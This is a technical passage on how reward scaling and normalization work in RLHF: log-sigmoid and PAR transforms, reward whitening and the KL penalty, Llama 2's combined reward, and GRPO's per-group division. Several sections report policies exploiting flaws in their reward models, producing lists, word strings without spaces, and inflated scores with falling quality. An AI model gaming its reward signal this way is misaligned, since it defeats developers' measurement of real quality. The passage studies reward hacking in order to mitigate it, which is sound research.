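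The transform also gives a natural way to combine goals. If judgments of a response's helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the probability that it is good on both is the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the two transformed rewards. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each goal has a joint probability of 81%. A response that beats it 45% of the time on one goal and 99% on the other has a joint probability of about 45%, so the balanced response is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both. Adding the original rewards would score the two responses equally, because the excellent result on one goal would make up for the poor result on the other.

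For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for each prompt. For harmlessness, the reference was variations on "I can't answer that". They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO at many strengths of KL penalty, and compared the results using a larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2. For both goals, training on the transformed rewards gave better results than training on the untransformed rewards at every distance from the starting policy. It also produced fewer very low and very high rewards, and fewer responses that exploited known weaknesses of the reward models, such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to consult a professional.

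The combined reward improved both goals more reliably than the best of nine weighted sums of the original rewards. It also did better in best-of-n sampling and close to the starting policy, where a policy has little chance to exploit the reward model, so some of the gain probably came from requiring both goals at once. The transform needed both steps in the helpfulness tests. Subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, as the theory predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse.

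The main test counted how often a response beat a threshold, which for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. The transformed reward used the same percentile as its reference, so it was designed for this kind of test. A count of wins cannot show whether the policy gave up a few very large improvements to get many small ones.

### Preference as reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref) itself as the reward, averaged over one or more responses from the starting model. They call the method preference as reward, or PAR. The policy's average reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer a response from the policy to one from the starting model. IPO maximizes the same kind of probability without a reward model.

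PAR's reward stays between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues argue that this bound mainly helps the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards. Large rewards make its predictions unstable, and the errors affect the policy's updates.

Dropping the logarithm changes what happens to very bad responses. The table compares two choices, with the reference at 0.

| Reward used | Certain 5, or an even chance of 50 or 0 | Certain −5, or an even chance of −50 or 0 |
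|---|---|---|
| Original | Gamble (25 against 5) | Certain −5 (−5 against −25) |
| Clipped at ±5 | Certain 5 (5 against 2.5) | Gamble (−2.5 against −5) |
| Log-sigmoid | Certain 5 (−0.01 against −0.35) | Certain −5 (−5.0 against −25.3) |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | Certain 5 (0.99 against 0.75) | Gamble (0.25 against 0.01) |

The log-sigmoid flattens strong preferences among good responses but keeps the strength of preferences against bad ones, while PAR flattens both. In the earlier medical example, referring every user to a doctor was better on average than answering directly with a 10% risk of a dangerous answer. If referral is the reference, PAR scores it at 0.50 and direct answers at 0.56, so training favors the dangerous policy. The log-sigmoid scores them at −0.69 and −2.48, so referral still scores higher.

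Fu and colleagues compared methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO. Once the model had trained for one pass through the prompts, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results. The win rates below are measured against the starting model and adjusted for response length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of ten.

| Reward used | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
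|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Original | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Minus running mean, divided by standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Limits on the reward can help, even though clipping failed here. The clipping limit moved with the running mean, so it could rise as the policy's rewards rose. In a separate test, fixed ceilings reduced the damage.

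The result for min-max rescaling is harder to explain by saturation. At any moment, this method applies the same multiplier and offset to every reward, which preserves their relative spacing, but it still came within four points of PAR. Both methods put rewards in a range about one unit wide. With the same KL coefficient, the penalty is therefore stronger relative to the rewards than it is when they have a standard deviation of 1. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on the original rewards also improved the win rate. Much of PAR's advantage may therefore come from the stronger relative penalty, and a fair comparison would tune the coefficient separately for each method.

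Later tests used Anthropic's helpfulness data and four models. With PPO on the original rewards, three of the models eventually got worse, two of them catastrophically, while PAR kept them stable. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with either reward. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. Two of the researchers also judged 200 responses from PAR-trained models and preferred them to the starting model's 70% and 71.5% of the time, but they did not judge responses from models trained on the original rewards. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly lets developers stop training later without ruining the model.

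### Are very high scores mistakes?

The case for saturation is strongest late in training. In runs by Zheng and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, scores kept rising while judges found no improvement or a decline. Fu and colleagues found that earlier in training, the reward model's predicted preferences matched actual win rates well. Moderate scores therefore seem more informative than extreme ones.

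Error alone does not justify saturation, however. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent and follow normal curves of equal width. The best estimate of quality is then half as far from the average as the score is, however high or low the score. A developer should therefore halve all the rewards, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

Saturation makes sense if large errors are more common than large differences in quality. Suppose instead that the reward model measures quality correctly, with a standard deviation of 1, except that one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the model and scores 6. About 97% of scores above 4 would then be mistakes, while nearly all scores around 1 would be right. Training would make this worse by teaching the policy to exploit the flaw more often. The long tails and the bias toward lists suggest that real reward models fail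 somewhat like this, though none of these studies measured how often a very high score was deserved.

The drawback of saturation is harder to see because the evaluations mostly counted wins and ignored their size. A developer can avoid part of it by choosing the reference carefully. In the earlier three-prompt example, the medical correction originally added 100 to the reward, and the two style improvements together added 0.4. If the better response to each prompt is the reference, the correction adds 99.3 after the log-sigmoid is applied, and the style improvements add 0.21. If the worse response is the reference, as it could be when the starting model usually makes the error, the correction adds only 0.69 and the style improvements 0.19.

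## Whitening rewards, from early RLHF to Llama 2

Clipping discards information about the strongest preferences. Dividing every reward by the standard deviation, which researchers have done since the first experiments with learned rewards, keeps the relative sizes of the differences. But it also changes the unit of reward, and so changes the weight of other terms in that unit, especially the KL penalty. The effect depends on which responses the engineer uses to compute the standard deviation, and on whether they divide before or after subtracting the penalty.

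### Why early researchers called the scale arbitrary

Christiano and colleagues gave the rewards they learned from comparisons of video clips a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation of 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games. They argued that the comparisons don't determine the average level of the rewards. Both clips in a comparison had the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same total to both. Such a constant could still change behavior if the agent could end an episode early, since a positive constant rewards the agent for every extra step. Christiano and colleagues had already removed this problem by making all episodes equally long, which they did because early endings gave away information about the task.

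They called the scale arbitrary too, which is only partly true. Doubling every reward preserves the order of any two clips, but under the Bradley-Terry model it raises a predicted 73% majority to 88%. The researchers could freely choose only the unit for training the agent. They noted that instead of normalizing, they could have adjusted the learning rate and the entropy bonus, a small reward for varied behavior. Normalizing let them keep the settings they used with the games' real scores.

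*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives the same argument that the reward scale is arbitrary. Every 100,000 steps, the researchers rescaled the reward model's output to have a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips collected for annotation. They found this value by experiment and reported that deep reinforcement learning was very sensitive to it.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the practice to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2 to continue stories and summarize articles, and normalized the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting policy's responses to keep its scale consistent throughout training. This mattered most when they collected new labels during training, because they then retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from a random final layer.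 Without normalization, each new reward model could have changed the effect of a given β.

OpenAI's later papers describe a smaller adjustment, a shift that leaves the Bradley-Terry unit unchanged. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shifted the rewards so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, did the same with demonstrations written by labelers, on the grounds that shifts don't affect the reward model's loss.

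The zero point does matter when the reward includes a fixed number. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarization work and gave a reward of −1 to any summary that did not end properly. They intended this as a penalty, but in one of their examples the starting model's summary scored −3.4 and the human reference scored −1.7, so a summary that did not end properly would have earned more than either.

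### Dividing before or after the KL penalty

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, distinguish two operations that other writers often conflate. Fixed normalization uses a mean and standard deviation that are estimated before reinforcement learning starts and then kept constant, while reward whitening recomputes the standard deviation for every batch. Many implementations also whiten the advantages, after subtracting the critic's predictions from the returns.

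Suppose that the engineer divides the scores by σ and then subtracts the KL penalty. The objective is

E[(r − μ)/σ] − β·KL = (1/σ)·(E[r] − μ − βσ·KL).

Multiplying the whole objective by σ and dropping the constant μ doesn't change which policy is best, so the penalty has a weight of βσ on the original reward scale. With β = 0.01, that weight is 0.04 if σ = 4 and 0.005 if σ = 0.5.

With this weight, the best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/(βσ)). Suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref and their original rewards differ by 0.05, which predicts a 51% majority for the better one. Under the best policy, the better response is 3.5 times as likely as the other when σ is 4, and about 22,000 times as likely when σ is 0.5.

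The order matters because whitening the sum of score and penalty does not have this effect. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that sum, the objective becomes

(E[r] − β·KL − m)/s,

and the penalty keeps its weight β relative to the score. Changing s mainly changes the size of the training steps.

| System | Operation | Position | Effective penalty on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
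| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Fixed mean and standard deviation | Before the penalty | βσ, constant for a given reward model |
| OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT models, 2020–2022 | Shift only | Before the penalty | β |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Whitening of the score | Before the penalty | βσ, which moves with σ |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024, optional setting | Whitening of each batch's token rewards | After the penalty | β |

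Ziegler and colleagues used more than one of these operations. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a guide to reproducing their code, treats normalization of the reward model and whitening during policy training as separate details. The whitening came after the penalty, so it didn't change the penalty's effective weight of βσ.

Fixed normalization passes the affine test, but it discards what σ means in log-odds. Suppose one reward model judges poems with a σ of 0.5, and another judges factual accuracy with a σ of 4. A response one standard deviation better than another should win 62% of comparisons between poems and 98% of comparisons about facts. After normalization, both improvements are worth 1, and with the same β they justify the same movement away from the starting policy. Treating them as equal is a strong assumption, although σ is also an imperfect measure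 of preference strength because overconfidence and longer training can raise it without any change in what people want.

The differences can be modest in practice. Huang and colleagues' reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave scores with standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 on validation data. The researchers set β to 0.05 and did not divide the scores by these figures. Doing so would have made the effective penalties 0.083, 0.068 and 0.096.

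An adaptive β removes most of the problem. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues raised β when the KL divergence was above a target and lowered it when it was below. Each update could change β by at most 2%, so correcting for a doubled reward scale would take about 35 updates. But Lambert reports that most modern implementations keep β constant, so the reward scale matters again.

### Llama 2's combined reward

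Meta whitened the score before subtracting the penalty when it trained Llama 2 with PPO. It had one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, each with an output between 0 and 1. The formula first selects one of the two:

- the safety score R_s, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response or if R_s is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score R_h otherwise.

Calling the selected score R_c, the final reward is

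R = whiten(log(R_c/(1 − R_c))) − β·KL.

The logit function undoes the sigmoid that squeezed each reward into the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but after this step they differ by 2.31 before whitening, so the reward no longer saturates near the top.

The selection treats preference strength less evenly. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets 2.20 if its safety score is just above 0.15, and −1.74 if it is 0.149. That tiny drop in safety lowers the reward by almost 4 points, yet raising the safety score from 0.151 to 0.99 doesn't change the reward at all. The switch can even favor a less safe response. A response with a helpfulness score of only 0.05 gets −2.94 if its safety score is above the threshold, so lowering its safety score to 0.149 would raise the reward by 1.2 points. A policy that is learning to be helpful should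 seldom produce such a response, but the formula allows it. The threshold also caught only 55% of unsafe responses in Meta's test. On untagged prompts, the responses it missed were rewarded for helpfulness alone.

Whitening then applies one mean and one standard deviation to the mixed scores from both models. Suppose half the scores come from each model and both sets have the same mean, but the safety scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the helpfulness scores 0.5. The combined standard deviation is 2.85, so whitening reduces the two standard deviations to 1.40 and 0.18, and safety differences remain eight times as large as helpfulness differences. The formula assumes that a unit from one model is equivalent to a unit from the other, even though the models were trained on different annotations made under different guidelines.

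Meta said it whitened rewards to increase stability and balance them properly against the KL penalty. The second reason has some merit, because the margin loss widened reward differences, which would otherwise have weakened the penalty. But Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, which is very low for a reward with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0.01, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a response by e¹⁰⁰ for each standard deviation of improvement. Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training, and stopped after 200 to 400 iterations. Early stopping therefore probably restrained the policy at least as much as β did.

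### How the rest of the batch changes a reward

When the code recomputes the standard deviation for each batch, a response's whitened reward depends on the other responses in the batch. Suppose 63 responses in a batch of 64 have rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last makes a dangerous error and gets −20. The batch's standard deviation rises to 2.67, so whitening shrinks the differences among the other 63 to 37% of their original size. In a batch of 512, the same outlier would shrink them only to 75%.

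Whitening also limits the outlier itself, so it works partly like clipping, with a limit that depends on the batch size. In a batch of n responses, no reward can end up more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is 7.9 for a batch of 64. The −20 becomes −7.4, and a reward of −100 would become −7.9. Differences within the batch would stay in proportion, because the −100 would shrink the ordinary differences more than the −20 does. Over many batches, though, an error five times as large has almost the same direct influence on training.

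The opposite problem appears when rewards become too similar. Suppose the reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Early in training, when scores have a standard deviation of 2, whitening reduces these errors to 0.05. If the policy later becomes so consistent that scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2, whitening increases the same errors to 0.5, half the standard deviation of the whitened scores. With Llama 2's order of operations, a fall in σ from 4 to 0.5 would also cut the effective KL penalty to an eighth, when the remaining differences between scores are least reliable.

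The usual argument for whitening is that it reduces noise in the gradient, the direction of each update. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) explains that subtracting a baseline preserves the order of responses but can change the variance of the gradients. If all rewards are near 100, training pushes up every response it samples, and chance largely decides which one gains most. Subtracting 100 leaves only the differences. This supports subtracting a baseline, but dividing by σ needs a separate justification, usually that it keeps the step size steady. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns against confusing the variance of rewards with the variance of gradient estimates.

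### What the whitening code does to length

Ziegler and colleagues' whitening function, which Huang and colleagues reprint, takes a batch of values v with mean m and variance s² and computes

(v − m)/√(s² + 10⁻⁸).

The tiny constant prevents division by zero but still allows the code to multiply differences by up to 10,000. The code returns the scaled values, which average zero, if the setting shift_mean is true, and adds the mean m back if it is false. Rewards of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 when shift_mean is true, and 2.78, 4 and 5.22 when it is false. PPO sets it to true for advantages and false for rewards.

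Restoring the mean matters because PPO assigns a reward to every token. Each token carries its own share of the KL penalty, and the last one also carries the reward model's score. If the rewards for a response of L tokens add up to R, the whitened total is

- (R − L·m)/s, with the mean removed
- (R + L·m·(s − 1))/s, with the mean restored.

Both expressions contain L, so whitening makes length itself affect the total reward. Suppose every response in a batch has 30 tokens and a score of 3, and the KL penalties are negligible. Then m = 0.1 and s = 0.54. Ten extra tokens would have the same effect as losing 1 point of original reward with the mean removed, or 0.46 points with it restored. Even the smaller length penalty equals the reward difference implied by a 61% majority, though no annotator expressed such a preference. If the average score were negative, the length penalty would become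 a bonus.

The scale s depends on the reward model's zero point, not only on how much the scores differ between responses. In the example, all the scores were equal, yet s was 0.54 because the last token's reward differed from the others. With 30-token responses and scores that have a standard deviation of 2, s is 0.37 if the scores average 0 and 0.97 if they average 5. Adding 5 to every score therefore leaves the preferences unchanged but makes the whitened differences between responses 2.7 times smaller.

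Whitening the advantages cancels part of this effect. Dividing every reward by s also divides the advantages by s if the critic's predictions adjust to the new scale, and whitening the advantages then removes that factor. The length term remains, and so do effects on the critic. For example, Huang and colleagues clipped the critic's loss when its predictions moved by more than 0.2. That limit is in units of reward, so how tightly it constrains the critic depends on the reward scale.

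### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models, and had GPT-3.5 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Models trained with whitening won less often and wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening performed about equally well.

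The best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of its comparisons, but win rates generally rose with length. The experiment can't show whether GPT-3.5 favored length itself or the longer summaries were better. The main length-controlled comparison comes from a single random seed of the largest model. The results for the smallest model are harder to interpret because two of its runs exploited the reward model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Those policies wrote strings of words without spaces and won less than 20% of the time.

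The lower win rate is thus poor evidence that whitening damages what the policy learns about quality. The length term in the whitening formula may be one reason the summaries are shorter, since it penalizes extra tokens once average scores become positive, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. A simple test would divide the token rewards by s without subtracting or restoring any mean, which removes the length term and keeps the change of scale.

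### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, tested a method that has no equivalent of advantage whitening. They noted that Hugging Face's TRL library whitens advantages in PPO and describes the step as important. With 1-billion-parameter policies, their method reached rewards similar to PPO's on summarization and dialogue, and GPT-4o mini preferred its responses to PPO's at every strength of KL penalty they tried. They used only 32 prompts per dataset, and the two methods differ in other ways, so the result shows that a method can match PPO's rewards without whitening, but not that PPO itself could do without it.

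Tests by Fu and colleagues showed that whitening does not stop a policy from exploiting its reward model either. Whitening shifts every score by the same amount and multiplies it by the same factor, so a mistakenly high score stays as far ahead of the others, in proportion, as it was before.

Researchers still need a common unit when they add other terms to the reward. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) includes a baseline that adds (1 − length/N)·σ to each score, where N is the maximum length and σ is a moving average of the batches' standard deviations. With N = 250, as in the paper's dialogue tests, 100 extra tokens lower the score by 0.4 standard deviations, whatever scale the reward model uses. For the weight of their KL penalty, the researchers instead tried five values from 0.0001 to 0.5. Such a search can compensate for an unsuitable unit, but only for the reward model and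 data used in the search.

Reward models still differ in scale. *RewardVerse* (September 2026) compares six models that score videos, after mapping their outputs to a range from 1 to 5. Two gave scores concentrated near the bottom, two gave many near the top, and only one gave a fairly broad and continuous distribution. A developer who replaced one of these models with another and kept β the same would, in effect, change the KL penalty. Normalization corrects a uniform change of scale, but it can't recover distinctions lost when a model gives many different videos nearly the same score. Dividing by a small σ would also enlarge that model's errors.

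Recent advice on the remedy varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average reward of the policy's responses, which corrects only the offset. *Dream2Reward* (2026), on robot manipulation, uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each task, so the mapping from raw to final reward stays the same throughout training. For language models, fixing these values avoids the batch effects and keeps the effective penalty constant. A standard deviation measures how much a model's scores vary, not how much people care about the difference, so the developer still has to choose β for that σ.

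## GRPO: giving every prompt the same spread of rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) divides each prompt's rewards by their own standard deviation, so every prompt ends up with the same spread of rewards, whether the original rewards differed greatly or only slightly. Batch whitening divides all the rewards in a batch by one standard deviation, so a large difference on one prompt stays larger than a small difference on another.

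### The algorithm

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO, with no critic to train or keep in memory. GRPO samples a group of K responses to the same prompt, uses their average reward as the baseline, and divides by their standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_K)) / std(r₁, …, r_K).

The advantage A_i depends only on how response i compares with the rest of its group, so developers often sample far more responses per prompt than with PPO, as Lambert notes. In DeepSeek's tests, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

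If four responses have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10, their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is 4.33, so their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433, which gives the same advantages. GRPO therefore gives the two groups equal weight when it updates the policy, even if the best response in the first group avoided a dangerous drug dose and the best one in the second only fixed a comma.

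With two responses, the better one always gets 1 and the other −1, so GRPO keeps only the sign of the reward difference. It treats a pair that splits annotators 51 to 49 the same way as a pair on which 99% agree. Larger groups keep some information about preference strength, because dividing by the standard deviation preserves the relative distances between responses to the same prompt.

### What the division does to strong preferences

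GRPO fails the affine test because its multiplier, one over the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, varies by prompt. In the earlier three-prompt example, if each group contained one response of each kind, two small improvements in style would outweigh a critical medical correction.

Standard implementations add the KL penalty after the division, as Meta did for Llama 2. The penalty's weight on the original reward scale is therefore again roughly βσ, but σ now differs for each prompt. In the two groups of four above, the weight is 4.3β for the dangerous dose and 0.043β for the comma, so the penalty is 100 times weaker for the comma, where the difference between responses matters less.

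Dividing by σ can make training favor the wrong behavior even on a single prompt, because σ depends on which responses are in the group. In the earlier medical example, a correct direct answer has a true reward of 1, a dangerous one −20 and a referral to a doctor 0.5. One direct answer in ten is dangerous, and the policy cannot distinguish it from the correct ones. In a group of four direct answers and four referrals, all four direct answers are correct about 66% of the time, and each gets an advantage of +1 while each referral gets −1. About 29% of the time, exactly one direct answer is dangerous. It gets −2.64 and the three correct ones get +0.42 each, for a total of −1.39 across the direct answers.

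Averaged over every possible number of dangerous answers, the four direct answers have a total advantage of +2.1, so training favors answering directly. If the engineer subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the total is −3.2 and training favors referral, which is the better policy. The division reverses the result because, like batch whitening, it limits how negative one response's advantage can be. In a group of eight, the advantage can't go below −2.65, however harmful the response.

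### Right and wrong answers

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Zichen Liu and colleagues, criticized two divisions in GRPO. Dividing each response's loss by its length weakens the penalty per token for long wrong answers, which may partly explain why responses grow longer during training. Dividing by σ weights questions differently depending on their difficulty, which Liu and colleagues call question-level difficulty bias. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions and uses r_i − mean(r) as the advantage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that multiplying this by the constant K/(K − 1) gives the advantage in RLOO, an older method that compares each response with the average of the others.

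Liu and colleagues studied tasks with checkable answers, where a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, GRPO therefore divides the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)), which gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this result to compare the two objectives. Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p). Raising a success rate from 45% to 55% adds 0.20 to GRPO's objective, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.64. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every question, but short of that they can favor different tradeoffs among questions.

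The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes GRPO as shouting about prompts that are almost decided and nearly whispering about contested ones. This is an exaggeration for a group of eight. The multiplier 1/σ is 2 for a group split 4–4 and 3.02 for one split 7–1, which is only 1.5 times as large. Even after this scaling, the absolute values of the advantages add up to more in the evenly split group (8) than in the 7–1 group (5.3).

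Measurements from real training show an even smaller difference. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports an average multiplier of 2.84 on prompts labeled unlearnable and 2.43 on easy ones, using groups of eight. How often a prompt contributed to training mattered more. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. Easy prompts produced a usable group an average of 5.26 times per run, compared with 2.14 times for unlearnable ones.

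Discarding those uniform groups introduces its own bias. If a policy solves a question 5% of the time, groups of eight that contain at least one correct answer have an average success rate of about 15%. The baseline is then too high, so correct answers to hard questions get too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

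A developer may want some questions to count more than others. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) studies training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It proves that the best policy under a KL penalty is the same as in ordinary training with each question's reward multiplied by k(1 − p\*)^(k−1), where p\* is that policy's success rate on the question. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a question the policy solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. GRPO's multiplier is 3.3 in both cases, so wanting to concentrate on hard questions would justify GRPO's large multiplier for the hard question but not for the easy one.

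Dividing by the standard deviation can do only limited damage when rewards are 0 or 1, because the multiplier stays within a narrow range in small groups and every correct answer had the same value to begin with. A reward model's scores have no such limits, and the multipliers for the drug dose and the comma differ by a factor of 100.

### Tests with reward-model scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the division with this kind of reward in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, sampled eight responses to each, and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o judged the quality of the trained models' responses. The last row of the table shows the number of meaningfully different answers a model gave to the same prompt.

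| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 win rate, creative writing | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The improvement in quality is fairly convincing, although Li and colleagues trained only one model per method and the uncertainty ranges for creative writing overlap slightly. When they repeated the comparison with two rewards that also encouraged diversity, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 and 3.5 points. The effect on diversity is small for the plain reward, since training still eliminated more than half of the distinct answers.

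They explain the result by writing each reward as f + ε, where f is the response's true quality and ε is the reward model's error. If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of σ comes from the errors, and dividing by σ enlarges them. Batch whitening does the same when rewards become too similar. A change in the KL penalty could also have contributed. If β was the same in both runs, removing the division strengthened the penalty relative to the rewards on every prompt with σ below 1, which would help preserve diversity.

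Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were 0 or 1. They attribute this to the rewards having no noise. The narrow range of multipliers could also explain it, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The same problem occurs when GRPO is used to train image generators. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes how reward models often give nearly identical scores to several images generated from one prompt. GRPO divides the differences between these scores by a tiny standard deviation, which turns negligible gaps into large advantages. The paper calls this "illusory advantage". Pref-GRPO instead compares the images in pairs and uses each image's win rate within the group as its reward.

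Win rates don't make small differences count for less. If four images score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If pairwise comparisons put the images in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give the same advantages. Any benefit must come from getting the order right more often, and *Pref-GRPO* argues that comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each one separately. The method makes GRPO's ordinal assumption explicit, since win rates don't measure how much better one image is than another.

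Removing the division does not stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts with Dr. GRPO. A larger reward model, standing in for human judges, compared its summaries with human-written ones. The trained model's win rate peaked at about 56% and then fell to 21%.

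Ono and colleagues trace such failures to responses whose advantage has the wrong sign, which makes training encourage responses it should discourage. They measure how small a change to the weights in the reward model's last layer would flip each sign, then shrink or reverse the advantages that flip most easily. With this correction, the win rate after training was 60%. Their analysis also suggests that a small σ is dangerous because, when a group's rewards are close together, slight errors can put a response on the wrong side of the average. Dividing by σ keeps the wrong sign and makes the mistake affect training as much as a clear, correct judgment would.

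### Forecasts that become too confident

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search for news and forecast events, a task in which the size of the reward is essential. They rewarded each forecast with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities (lower is better).

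Dividing by σ can destroy this property. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Raising a forecast by a small d improves its Brier score by about 0.8d if the event happens and worsens it by about 3.2d if it doesn't. These effects balance on average, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.2 × 3.2, so training doesn't push the forecasts away from 80%. But all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, and their scores are four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. After the division, both effects have the same size. The event happens more often than not, so training pushes the forecast up, even as it approaches 100%.

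Ye and colleagues prove more generally that, in large groups, dividing by the spread makes the policy's target probabilities proportional to q_k/σ_k, where q_k is the true probability of outcome k and σ_k is the spread of the scores when k occurs. In the example, the target moves from 80% to 94%, and it moves further as the forecasts change. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Subtracting the mean without dividing leaves the direction of the average update unchanged.

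To test this, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. They then evaluated it on 230 later events, most of them forecast on several dates.

| Rule used as the reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Assigning every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. The two rewards did not differ significantly in how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. The division had mainly made the model too confident.

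Invalid forecasts account for part of the gap in the first row. With the division, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were invalid and received the worst possible score, compared with three without it. Excluding them would roughly halve the gap. In the second row, only 10 and 13 forecasts were invalid, and the gap is just as large. Ye and colleagues also found significantly better scores without the division when they compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs.

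An evaluation that checked only the most likely outcome would have missed nearly all of this damage. The win counts in most tests of GRPO with reward models have the same weakness.

### When rewards depend on the rest of the group

Subtracting the mean is normally harmless because one response doesn't affect the rewards of the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards where it does, such as a bonus for differing from the other responses in the group. A response unlike the others raises their bonuses as well as its own, which increases the mean subtracted from its reward.

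With two responses, the bonus cancels completely, so two different good answers get an advantage of zero, just as two copies of the same good answer do. Gao and colleagues prove that for a bonus based on pairs, GRPO with groups of K responses keeps a fraction (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the intended weight, which is a third for groups of four and three-sevenths for groups of eight. They compare this to a tournament in which each response gains by beating the others, even when doing so lowers their rewards.

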